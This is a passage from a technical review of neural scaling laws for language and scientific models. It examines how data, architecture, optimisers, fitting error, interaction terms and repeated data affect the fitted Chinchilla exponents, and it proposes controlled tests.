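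Text quality could also change the coefficients without changing the exponents. If a cleaner token is worth two ordinary ones at every scale, cleaning the text divides B by 2^beta and leaves beta unchanged. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes adding parameters for data quality to the formula.

### Model shape and architecture

The Gemstones are 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, in 11 widths and 18 depths. McLeish and colleagues trained each one on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate after warmup and saved it every 2 billion tokens. They also decayed the learning rate from some checkpoints and repeated the first 100 billion tokens of training at half the learning rate. They estimated the exponent a from the lower envelope of the training curves (a variant of Approach 1) and from a parametric fit.

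| Checkpoints used | a from the envelope | a from the parametric fit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| More than 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| With learning-rate decay | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.60 | 0.70 |

All these estimates come from the same 22 architectures and the same text. When compute increases a thousandfold, the best model becomes 24 times as large if a is 0.46 and about 125 times as large if a is 0.70.

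The exponent of 0.80 probably results from dropping the shorter runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, even the largest Gemstone model needs only 40 billion tokens. If every available checkpoint has more than 120 billion, the best choice at each compute budget is the largest model that can reach 120 billion tokens. Its size, C/(6 × 120 billion), grows in direct proportion to the compute C, which would give an exponent of 1. With only a few model sizes to choose from, the estimate can be somewhat lower.

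McLeish and colleagues then picked five of their models that resembled models in the Chinchilla data and matched the token counts. Refitting the formula to this selection raised *a* for the Chinchilla data from 0.51 to 0.61 and lowered *a* for the Gemstones from 0.70 to 0.63. The gap between the two suites shrank from 0.18 to 0.02. Five models are too few to establish that the suites share an exponent, but the result suggests that most of the original gap came from the choice of runs in each fit.

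Liu and Gore's free fit to the Farseer suite differs from Besiroglu and colleagues' Chinchilla refit by 2.1 standard errors in alpha and 0.8 in beta. The quoted errors are probably too small, so the two independently designed suites could share the same exponents.

Both comparisons treat model size as a single number, which works less well for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. N could mean all the parameters or just those in use, and C ≈ 6ND holds only for the second definition. The choice changes A but not alpha if the share in use is the same at every size, but if larger models use a smaller share, the two definitions give different values of alpha for the same losses.

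### Optimisers

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, scales the update to each parameter separately. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that the update has similar strength in every direction. If Muon needs half as many tokens as AdamW at every scale, switching to it changes B but does not change beta. If that fraction changes with D, the two optimisers have different values of beta.

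Early comparisons of optimisers didn't separate these cases. According to *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026), *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (J. Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) fitted the loss as a power of compute alone and found that Muon was up to twice as efficient. Such a fit can't separate alpha from beta. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues expressed each optimiser's advantage as a multiple of the training tokens and found that the multiple shrank as models grew, which a formula without N can't describe.

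Volkova and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Besides AdamW and Muon, they used Scion, Shampoo and SOAP. Scion resembles Muon but limits the size of each update, while Shampoo and SOAP adjust updates using an estimate of the loss's curvature. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each optimiser. The table lists the results in order of E, with the reported uncertainty after each value.

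| Optimiser | E | alpha | beta | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Shampoo | 2.00 ± 0.07 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.37 |
| SOAP | 2.00 ± 0.23 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Muon | 1.90 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Scion | 1.80 ± 0.11 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.41 |

If E is the entropy of the text, it should be the same for every optimiser, because all the models were trained on the same text. But the fitted E varies by 0.31 nats between optimisers, and alpha is lower where E is lower. For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, the AdamW and Scion fits predict nearly the same loss, 2.47 and 2.45, but divide it differently among the formula's terms. The parameter term is 0.27 nats in the AdamW fit and 0.50 in the Scion fit.

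The quoted uncertainties make the exponents look more distinct than they are. Volkova and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted the formula, and reported the standard deviation of the results. Those refits share nearly all their data, so their spread understates the true error. The standard jackknife correction multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs minus one. Their grids imply 24 or 28 runs per fit, so the factor is about 5. The corrected standard error of alpha is about 0.15 for both AdamW and Scion. Their alphas differ by 0.15, which is 3.5 standard errors of the difference using the table's uncertainties, but less than one after the correction. The jackknife is only approximate for a fit this unstable, but it supports the team's conclusion that the separate exponents are unreliable.

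The narrow range of ratios made this likely from the start. Kricheli and colleagues point out that the four ratios fail their design check, which requires the variance of k^(-beta) to be at least 0.012. With a beta of 0.28, the variance is 0.0036.

As an alternative, Volkova and colleagues fitted

L = A/(r N)^alpha + B/(q D)^beta + E

where r and q describe how efficiently an optimiser uses parameters and data compared with AdamW. They estimated the five constants from the AdamW runs, then only r and q for each of the others. For one family of models, r was 0.95 or 0.96 for every optimiser, while q ranged from 1.55 for Shampoo to 2.57 for SOAP. Muon's q of 2.08 means that it needed about half as many tokens, which lowers the data term by 24% when beta is 0.38. For the other family, which differed in both architecture and text, Muon's q was only 1.41.

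When both versions were fitted to models below a billion parameters, the shared version predicted the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error of the separate fits. This is good evidence that a fit with two constants per optimiser extrapolates more reliably than one with five, at least to models twice as large. It's weaker evidence that the optimisers share exponents. For the first family, the shared version's error on the runs it was fitted to was 22 to 27 times that of the separate fits. If these are mean squared errors in the log of the loss, the typical error rose from about 0.35% to 1.8%, which is too large an increase to be explained by having three fewer constants per optimiser.

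The procedure may cause part of that misfit. AdamW's constants are poorly determined, and the fits for every other optimiser reuse them, including an E of 2.11, which is higher than the E from any of those optimisers' separate fits. Fitting all the runs at once, with a common E, alpha and beta but separate A and B for each optimiser, would test the shared exponents more fairly.

Volkova and colleagues analysed gradient descent on a quadratic loss whose curvature follows a power law. With plain gradient descent, the data term falls as a power of the number of steps. An accelerated version raises that power by 1, so the optimiser changes the exponent. To reconcile this with a beta shared across optimisers, they assume that a real model's loss is a power of the loss in the theory. They choose that power to make the exponents match, so the calculation can't test whether optimisers share an exponent.

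Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, compared five optimisers on random-feature regression, using data with six different spectra. Preconditioned optimisers such as Shampoo, which rescale updates using estimates of curvature, had larger values of alpha for the number of features. The difference was greatest for a spectrum with s near 1.5. The approximation error is defined by the best possible model of each size, so it doesn't depend on the optimiser. Any effect of the optimiser on the measured alpha must therefore come from training, which would make the training shortfall depend on N. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect also occurs in language models, and cite evidence that the advantage of preconditioned optimisers may shrink with scale.

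### Cells and particle collisions

The highest exponents come from biology. In *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) trained transformers on gene-expression profiles, which record how active each of 18,080 genes is in a single cell. A separate network first turned each profile into eight tokens. The researchers kept the ratio of width to depth constant, searched for a good learning rate at each model size, and fitted the formula to 22 runs with 1.3 million to 84 million parameters. The fit gave an alpha of 0.81, a beta of 0.57 and an E of 2.90.

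These exponents give a = 0.41, not far from the 0.46 that Hoffmann and colleagues published for text, but g = 0.33, about twice the value for text. Sharipov and colleagues measured D in cells instead of tokens, which changes B by a constant factor but doesn't affect beta.

The published fit has no error bars, but we can use the formula to estimate how well the runs constrain each exponent. If E were 2.85 instead of 2.90, a beta of 0.39 with a suitable B would match the published fit to within about 0.007 nats for every D in the range. This difference is smaller than the fit's average error of 0.008 nats, so the data barely distinguish a beta of 0.57 from one of 0.39. They constrain alpha better, because compensating for the same change in E with an alpha of 0.38 would raise the predicted loss by about 0.03 nats for mid-sized models. But the parameter term of the largest model is only 0.008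 nats, so the estimate of alpha depends mostly on models with fewer than 20 million parameters.

The team also predicted the loss of four held-out runs to within 0.5%. These errors are much larger as a share of the reducible loss, because E makes up nearly all of the total loss. For the run with the most data, the 0.4% error is 0.012 nats, a fifth of the predicted reducible loss.

In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters) on a particle physics task: classifying jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They pre-trained them on different mixtures of simulated jets, then fine-tuned all of them on the same classification task.

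| Pre-training data | a from IsoFLOP curves | a from the parametric fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary jets (quarks and gluons) | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary jets and two-part decays of hypothetical particles | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary jets and three- or four-part decays | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| All of these | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The reported uncertainties are between 0.001 and 0.009, but they come from resampling only the test set. For ordinary jets, the two methods give values of a that differ by 0.10. Adding the decays lowers a by more than 0.10 under either method, so the shift is probably real.

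It isn't a shift in the exponents for pre-training, though. Uslu and colleagues measured the loss after fine-tuning, and their D and C count only the fine-tuning. If useful pre-training is worth T extra examples, the data term becomes B/(D + T)^beta. Its slope on logarithmic axes is then

beta D/(D + T)

instead of beta. With equal exponents and a T of 2.5 times D, a falls from 0.50 to 0.22 without any change in the underlying alpha or beta. This can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training helped larger models more, which a constant T doesn't allow for. But it makes a testable prediction, that a should drift back towards one half as fine-tuning gets longer.

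Exponents can vary widely between groups within this field. Uslu and colleagues cite *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (Vigl, Hartman and colleagues, 2026), which reports an alpha of 0.44 and a beta of 0.22. These give a = 0.33, compared with the 0.52 that Uslu and colleagues found on the same task without pre-training. The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the detectors at CERN, used a larger and more realistic dataset and found an alpha of 0.68 and a beta of 0.07, which give a = 0.09.

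### How much of the spread exceeds fitting error

The table collects the estimates. A dash means the value doesn't appear alongside the estimate. Some values of a come from the fitted exponents. For DeepSeek LLM, N and D are the compute-optimal values at its smallest and largest budgets.

| Study | N (parameters) | D (tokens unless stated) | alpha | beta | a | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
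| Chinchilla runs, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 million–16 billion | 5–500 billion | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, C4 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | – |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, GitHub | – | – | – | – | 0.53 | – |
| DeepSeek LLM | 23 million–1.6 billion | 0.7–32 billion | – | – | 0.52 | – |
| Ardalani and colleagues, five filtered datasets | 100 million–8 billion | 0.1–200 billion | 0.26–0.44 | 0.16–0.23 | 0.30–0.48 | – |
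| Ardalani and colleagues, Common Crawl and three mixtures with question-and-answer rewrites | 100 million–8 billion | 0.1–200 billion | 0.38–0.48 | 0.29–0.34 | 0.38–0.46 | – |
| McLeish and colleagues, envelope | 50 million–2 billion | 2–350 billion | – | – | 0.46–0.80 | – |
| McLeish and colleagues, parametric fit | 50 million–2 billion | 2–350 billion | – | – | 0.67–0.75 | – |
| Volkova and colleagues, AdamW | 50 million–1.5 billion | 1.5–300 billion | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.03–0.04, leaving out one run |
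| Volkova and colleagues, four other optimisers | 50 million–1.5 billion | 1.5–300 billion | 0.34–0.46 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.01–0.08, leaving out one run |
| Sharipov and colleagues, single cells | 1.3–84 million | 38–362 million cells | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.41 | – |
| Uslu and colleagues, jets without pre-training | 3,000–10.5 million | up to 77 million jets | – | – | 0.52 | 0.002, test set only |
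| Uslu and colleagues, jets with full pre-training | 3,000–10.5 million | up to 77 million jets | – | – | 0.22 | 0.005, test set only |

Several teams have analysed the Chinchilla runs, and the spread of their results indicates the size of the fitting error. Depending on the method and the selection of runs, the estimates range from 0.48 to 0.61 for a and from 0.31 to 0.46 for beta. A new estimate within these ranges is not evidence that the exponent really differs. The estimates of a for C4, GitHub and DeepSeek LLM all fall within the range above.

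Most of the Gemstones estimates fall outside that range, but they vary almost as much among themselves, and their gap from Chinchilla's nearly disappears when the runs are selected in the same way. The exponents for different optimisers differ by less than their corrected errors. There is therefore no good evidence that architecture or optimiser changes alpha or beta for language models. There is no good evidence that they stay the same either, because these experiments could easily miss a real difference of 0.1. Raising the exponent a by 0.1 would double the best model size after a thousandfold increase in compute.

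Among the language-model studies, only the one by Ardalani and colleagues reports differences clearly larger than the yardstick. It also has the most suitable design, with the same model sizes and over 100 runs for each dataset. Its weakness is the fit, particularly the values of E. Refitting those runs with a plausible lower limit on E, and computing bootstrap intervals for the differences between datasets, would show whether filtering changes the exponents. Until then, the study's recommended ratios of tokens to parameters are a poor basis for planning a large run.

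Ordinary fitting error is unlikely to explain why alpha is 0.81 for single-cell data but 0.35 for language. But the single-cell models are much smaller than nearly all the Chinchilla models, so the difference could come from domain, scale or both.

### What a controlled test would hold fixed

A test of one factor should keep everything else the same, including the grid of N and D, the parameter-counting method, the width-to-depth ratio, the tokeniser, the learning-rate schedule and the fitting code. Parameter counts need particular care if vocabulary size differs between conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that adding a constant to every model's count changes the fitted alpha, so counting the embedding in only one condition would create a false difference in alpha. The grid should also span a wider range of tokens per parameter than Volkova and colleagues used.

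Tuning optimisers equally means finding the best learning rate and batch size for each one at each model size, with the same number of trials. Volkova and colleagues chose most settings on their 50-million-parameter model, then searched only over learning rates for the larger ones. If the other settings suit large models less well, the loss falls more slowly with N than it would with full tuning, and the fitted alpha is too low. Volkova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qiu, Chen and colleagues, which found that the advantage of preconditioned optimisers can disappear when settings aren't scaled correctly with model size.

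The refit of the Chinchilla data used 240 runs and estimated beta with a standard error of 0.02. If a new test has similar scatter and a similar range of D, and errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, detecting a difference of 0.1 in beta at two standard errors would take roughly 80 runs per condition, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take roughly 300. Volkova and colleagues had fewer than 30 runs.

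For optimisers, there is a way to avoid estimating E. Train both on the same text at the same N and D, and subtract one loss from the other. E cancels. If the optimisers also share alpha, beta and A, the difference is

(B1 - B2)/D^beta

where B1 and B2 are the two values of B. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of minus beta, and it is the same line for every model size. A curved line would suggest different values of beta, while separate lines for different sizes would mean that the optimiser also affects the parameter term or that model size and data interact. The difference should be large enough to measure. If Muon lowers the data term by 24%, the refit's constants predict a gap of 0.07 nats at 30 billion tokens and 0.03 at 300 billion.

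Each corpus has its own entropy, so subtraction doesn't remove E when the training text changes. The analyst then has to fit the formula to all the corpora together, once with shared exponents and once with separate exponents for each corpus. E, A and B can differ between corpora in both fits. Comparing how well the two fits predict the losses of larger models that were left out of both can show whether the extra exponents help.

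## Testing whether the additive form holds across scale, long training and repeated data

The Chinchilla formula uses the same five constants for small and large models, for short and long training, and for fresh and repeated text. If the formula has the wrong form, fits to small and large models will give different constants even when the text, optimiser and tuning are the same, so some of the spread in the exponents could come from the formula itself.

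### Testing additivity with four runs

Any additive law has the form f(N) + g(D), whatever the shapes of f and g. Take a small model, N1, and a large one, N2, and train each on a short text, D1, and a long one, D2. The longer text lowers the loss of both models by g(D1) - g(D2), so

[L(N1, D1) - L(N1, D2)] - [L(N2, D1) - L(N2, D2)] = 0.

E cancels when the four losses are combined, and the test does not require estimates of the exponents. If each loss has an independent random error of 0.01 nats, the combination has an error of 0.02 nats. The test has to use the loss rather than its logarithm, because the same drop in nats is a larger fraction of a large model's lower loss and so changes the logarithm more.

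For an idea of how far from zero the result could be, consider Skaling, the law that Videau and colleagues propose:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^alpha + B/D^beta)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, extra text helps large models more than small ones. Videau and colleagues fitted the formula to 134 of their own runs and got k = 0.31. With their constants, going from 2 billion to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.47 nats for a model with 200 million parameters and by 0.65 nats for one with 2 billion. Their additive fit to the same runs gives a reduction of 0.47 nats for both models. An experimenter could easily detect this difference of 0.18 nats with four well-tuned runs.

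With a full grid of runs, the same idea applies to a two-way table of losses by model size and training length. The test takes each run's loss, subtracts the average for its model size and the average for its training length, and adds back the overall average. If the law is additive, only noise remains. If the remainder varies systematically with D/N, that is evidence of an interaction. If the residuals of a Chinchilla fit instead show a curved trend against N alone, the parameter term may not be a power law, but the two terms could still add.

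Poor tuning can create an apparent interaction between model size and amount of text. If the learning rate is wrong only for large models trained on little text, their losses will be too high, and more text will appear to help large models more than small ones. Videau and colleagues acknowledge that differences in tuning may partly explain why k varies between datasets. When an interaction appears, it is worth retuning the runs that combine extreme model sizes and amounts of text before changing the formula.

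Another test is to compare the formula with a flexible curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs with kernel regression and a small neural network, and recommends both over the Chinchilla formula because they had lower average squared errors on held-out runs. But the held-out runs were chosen at random, in 20 different splits, which mostly tests interpolation. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their main fit could also account for much of the squared error. Holding out the largest models, then the longest runs, then both would be closer to how developers use the formula.

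### Curvature in the compute frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the first, middle and last thirds of their compute frontier had different slopes. If the formula is right, only one of the two relevant frontiers should be straight.

The lowest loss at each compute budget should follow a curve on logarithmic axes because it includes the constant E. With the 2024 refit's constants, the slope of log loss against log compute is -0.067 at 10^19 FLOPs and -0.027 at 10^22. Straight lines fitted to different thirds of this curve will have different slopes even if the formula is exact.

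The best model size at each budget, however, should follow a straight line with slope a. Hoffmann and colleagues report that this frontier also bends, towards smaller models at large budgets. Approach 3's recommendation of smaller models is no longer evidence for the bend, because it resulted largely from early stopping. The bend could be real, or it could come from the limited choice of model sizes at either end of the frontier, or from tuning that suits some sizes better than others.

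Skaling doesn't explain a bend in the best model size either, because raising the reducible loss to a power changes its value but not the location of its minimum. The best model size is still a power of compute, with exponent beta/(alpha + beta). A reader can test for a bend by adding a squared term in log C to the fit of log N_opt and checking whether its coefficient stays away from zero when the runs are resampled.

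### Kaplan and colleagues' coupled form

The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 already had an interaction. Their loss is

(u + v)^alpha_D, with u = (N_c/N)^(alpha_N/alpha_D) and v = D_c/D.

Their separate fits to model size and data gave alpha_N = 0.076, alpha_D = 0.095, N_c = 8.8 × 10^13 and D_c = 5.4 × 10^13. The limits of this formula differ from those of the additive form:

| Limit | Kaplan and colleagues | Chinchilla formula |
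|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data | (N_c/N)^alpha_N | E + A/N^alpha |
| Unlimited parameters | (D_c/D)^alpha_D | E + B/D^beta |
| Both unlimited | 0 | E |

The effect of data also changes between the limits. When data are plentiful, expanding the bracket shows that a finite D raises the loss by a fraction of about

alpha_D (D_c/D) (N/N_c)^(alpha_N/alpha_D).

This penalty is proportional to N^0.74/D if we use the ratio of exponents that Kaplan and colleagues quote, though the rounded exponents above give 0.80 instead of 0.74. The excess loss therefore falls as 1/D when data are plentiful, but the total loss falls only as D^(-0.095) when data are scarce. In the Chinchilla formula, the data term has the same exponent everywhere.

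With the constants above, limiting the dataset to 10 billion tokens adds 0.02 nats to the loss of a model with 100 million parameters and 0.32 nats to the loss of one with 10 billion. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the same limit adds 0.46 nats to both.

Much of this contrast comes from how D is defined. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, D counts unique tokens. Their standard run processed about 131 billion tokens, but their datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion, so most models saw the same text several times, and the researchers used early stopping to limit overfitting. Their formula therefore describes the effect of having too little distinct text.

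For training on effectively unlimited text, Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, with S_min for the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size:

L(N, S_min) = (N_c/N)^alpha_N + (S_c/S_min)^alpha_S

This one is additive, so the results suggest that model size interacts with the amount of unique text but not, at least to a first approximation, with the length of training. In one-pass training these two quantities are equal, and the Chinchilla formula has a single term for both.

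### Farseer and the cost of extra constants

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found an interaction in one-pass training too. They trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, and proposed a law called Farseer:

L(N, D) = F(N) + B(N)/D^beta(N)

F(N) replaces both E and the parameter term, while B(N) and beta(N) are the data term's coefficient and exponent, which both depend on model size. Each of the three functions has the form exp(p N^q + r) with its own p, q and r, so the formula has nine constants.

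The fitting method starts from differences. For each model size, Li, Zheng and colleagues subtracted the loss at √2 times D from the loss at D. This removes F(N), so a straight line through the logarithms of the differences gives beta for that size without an estimate of E. They then fitted smooth curves through the values for all sizes. Their published constants imply the following, in bits per character:

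| Parameters, without embeddings | F(N), loss with unlimited data | beta(N) | Data term at 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

At 20 billion tokens, the data term is more than three times as large for the largest model as for the smallest. If these values are right, a single beta is an average that depends on which model sizes a study includes.

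However, beta might vary with the ratio of tokens to parameters rather than with N. No run in the main grid used more than 4.1 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the 6.4-billion-parameter models trained on at most about 107 billion tokens, or 17 per parameter. Smaller models could train at far higher ratios. If the slope along D steepens as the ratio rises, fitting by model size will make the change look like an effect of N.

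The formula also behaves implausibly as N grows without bound. F(N) goes to zero and the data term goes to 0.002 bits per character for any D, so a large enough model would predict new text almost perfectly after training on a single page. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted Farseer to 117 runs on code and also got an irreducible loss of zero. The paper suggests that performance may have no theoretical ceiling, but a formula's limit far outside the data it was fitted to is weak evidence for that.

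On six targets outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Li, Zheng and colleagues report an average error of 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. Farseer's error is 81% lower, although they describe the difference as a 433% reduction.

Videau and colleagues refitted the Farseer runs and found much less benefit. The table gives their average percentage errors on runs left out of the fit.

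| Held-out runs | Chinchilla (5 constants) | Skaling (6) | Farseer (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer runs, within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 1.73 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 2.37 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 4.13 |
| Both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 2.43 |
| Their own runs, within the fitted range | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| Larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| More tokens | 1.44 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
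| Both | 5.17 | 0.70 | 3.98 |

With suitable constants, the Farseer formula can closely reproduce the Chinchilla formula, so a Farseer error twice as large as Chinchilla's within the fitted range suggests that the search for constants failed. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fitted the Farseer formula more successfully. When it held out the tenth of the Farseer runs with the most compute, the Farseer formula had an error of 0.7% and the Chinchilla formula 2.2%. The errors on the code runs were closer, at 0.82% for Farseer and 1.03% for Chinchilla, but *Scaling Laws for Code* measured these on the same runs it used for fitting.

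Fitting all nine constants is therefore worth trying on a grid of several hundred runs with many training lengths at each model size, but few studies have such a grid. Skaling gets most of the improvement with one extra constant. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that Skaling predicted a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model better than the Chinchilla formula, which fitted poorly at extreme values of N and D.

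Skaling isn't always more accurate. On the original Chinchilla runs, Videau and colleagues got a k of 0.77, and Skaling's error was 0.51% against 0.63% for longer training, but 1.28% against 1.16% for larger models. They also report that Skaling does well when fitted only to the lowest-compute runs, with small models or short training. In that test on their own grid, both fits put A at the upper limit of the search, so the errors there are weak evidence about the formulas.

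The new constant also trades off against E. On the Farseer runs, E drops from 0.45 in the additive fit to 0.03 in the Skaling fit. Videau and colleagues don't interpret this as evidence that the irreducible loss is close to zero. A small k makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, and this slower fall can take the place of a constant term over the range of the data.

Adding an interaction hasn't settled how to allocate compute either, so a better loss forecast doesn't guarantee a better allocation. Li, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. From the same family of runs, Videau and colleagues conclude that it falls, roughly as C^(-0.11) with Skaling and C^(-0.15) when they estimate the slopes of the loss surface without a formula. When they fit Skaling to their own runs, its constants imply a rising ratio. On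 simulated particle-physics data, *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026) found similar allocation exponents with the Chinchilla formula, Skaling and two laws that include repetition.

### Very low and very high ratios of tokens to parameters

Liu and Gore argue that the additive form holds in the limit of large, well-trained models, where interactions become small corrections, so they left undertrained runs out of their fits. If they are right, the interaction should fade as training gets longer, and an additive fit without the short runs should predict the long ones well. To test this, an analyst could drop the same runs, fit both the additive formula and Skaling to the rest, and compare their errors on the largest models.

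Developers care about high ratios of training tokens to parameters because a small model takes less compute to run. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so if a model will serve many users, the compute saved by keeping it small can exceed the extra compute needed to train it for longer. According to Kricheli and colleagues, Sardana and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues (2024) varied the ratio from about 5 to 640.

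Suppose that alpha equals beta and that every model trains at the same ratio M = D/N. Substituting N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6) into the Chinchilla formula gives

L - E = (A M^(alpha/2) + B M^(-alpha/2)) (C/6)^(-alpha/2).

Overtraining changes the coefficient but not the exponent of compute, so on logarithmic axes the reducible losses for different ratios form parallel lines. Skaling also produces parallel lines when alpha equals beta, so they are not evidence for additivity. The laws differ in the spacing between the lines. The next table shows how much more reducible loss a model has than the best model with the same compute. It assumes that, for each law, the best ratio is 20 and reducible loss falls with compute as C^(-0.175).

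| Tokens per parameter | Additive (k = 1) | k = 0.77 | k = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 640 | 19% | 24% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 82% | 124% |

At 80 tokens per parameter, with a reducible loss of 0.3 nats, the additive law and the law with k = 0.41 differ by only 0.012 nats. At 640 tokens per parameter, they differ by 0.066 nats. So a study that trains models near the best ratio of tokens to parameters can fit the additive formula closely and still underestimate the loss penalty from overtraining.

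Videau and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on the Farseer runs. They grouped the runs by ratio, held out the eight with the most compute in each group, and fitted each law to all the remaining runs.

| Tokens per parameter | Chinchilla error | Skaling error | Farseer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8–7 | 1.52% | 0.45% | 0.46% |
| 10–40 | 3.47% | 0.88% | 1.20% |
| 56–158 | 1.94% | 0.42% | 0.73% |

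The Chinchilla formula did worst at ordinary ratios. An interaction can affect the middle of the grid as well as the corners, because the same constants have to fit both, and a fit that balances the two can fail when the whole grid moves to more compute. A separate power law for each ratio had an average error of 0.99%, compared with 2.34% for the Chinchilla formula and 0.60% for Skaling. Such a power law is a simple alternative for forecasting at a fixed ratio, but it can't be used to choose the ratio.

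There is less evidence about heavier overtraining. Bryant and Liu refitted 35 of Gadre and colleagues' runs, with ratios of up to 640 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla formula had an error of 3.7% on the held-out runs, but only four runs were held out.

Measuring an interaction also requires runs with a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. Kricheli and colleagues show that if every run has the same ratio, an interaction term adds another combination of constants that the data can't determine. Videau and colleagues point out a further problem with the obvious term, G/(N^mu D^nu). G has to be negative if extra text helps large models more, but a negative term that shrinks slowly with N can make the predicted loss rise as the model grows.

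### When training repeats its data

When training data is repeated, the model processes more tokens than the dataset contains. Let D be the number of unique tokens and T the number of tokens processed, so that T/D is the number of passes, or epochs. Each extra pass adds optimiser steps but no new text.

Hoffmann and colleagues limited their conclusions to a single pass over the data, although Chinchilla's training repeated some data. Its 1.4 trillion tokens included about 1.24 passes over MassiveWeb, the largest source, and 3.4 over Wikipedia.

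Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) extended the formula by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

D' = D + D R* [1 - exp(-(T/D - 1)/R*)]

The fitted constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, for example, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, and extra passes can never raise that multiple above 16. Bryant and Liu describe how the extension treats model size similarly, using an effective N that levels off once a model is too large for the amount of unique text.

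The effective amount of data can never fall below D, so in this formula repetition may be useless but can't be harmful. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found runs in which it was harmful. The excess loss, compared with fresh text at the same compute, depended on

z = (T/D - 1)/(D/N),

the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters that makes five passes over 10 billion tokens has a z of 0.4, and one with 4 billion parameters has a z of 1.6. Adding a power of z to the Chinchilla formula fitted all 175 runs with an error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data formula.

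*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace et al., 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to single-pass runs, then used it to predict repeated runs as if every token were fresh. The prediction errors grew as a power of the number of repetitions, and faster for larger models and smaller datasets. The paper therefore kept T in the data term, so that repeated tokens still help the model train, and added a separate overfitting penalty that increases with each pass. A reader with a few repeated runs can compare them with a single-pass fit in the same way, without first choosing a repetition law.

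Even T and D together may not be enough to predict the loss when a corpus repeats some sources more than others. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) devoted a tenth of the training tokens to repeats of a small pool of text and varied the size of the pool. The fitted excess loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. Models trained on two corpora with the same average number of passes can therefore have different losses.

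### A saturating formula with an overfitting term

Bryant and Liu combine these effects in one formula:

L(N, D, T) = E + (L0 - E) h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^alpha + b/T^beta + c N^gamma/D^delta

Here a is a coefficient, not the allocation exponent. L0 is the loss from uniform guessing, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.37 nats for 32,000 tokens. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. As h grows, the loss approaches L0, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it wrongly grows without limit for tiny models and very short runs. L is the lowest validation loss during training, so the formula assumes that the developer stops before overfitting raises that loss.

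To recover the Chinchilla formula, set T equal to D, make the overfitting part negligible and suppose that h is small. Then h/(1 + h) is approximately h, and

L ≈ E + (L0 - E)a/N^alpha + (L0 - E)b/D^beta,

so A = (L0 - E)a and B = (L0 - E)b.

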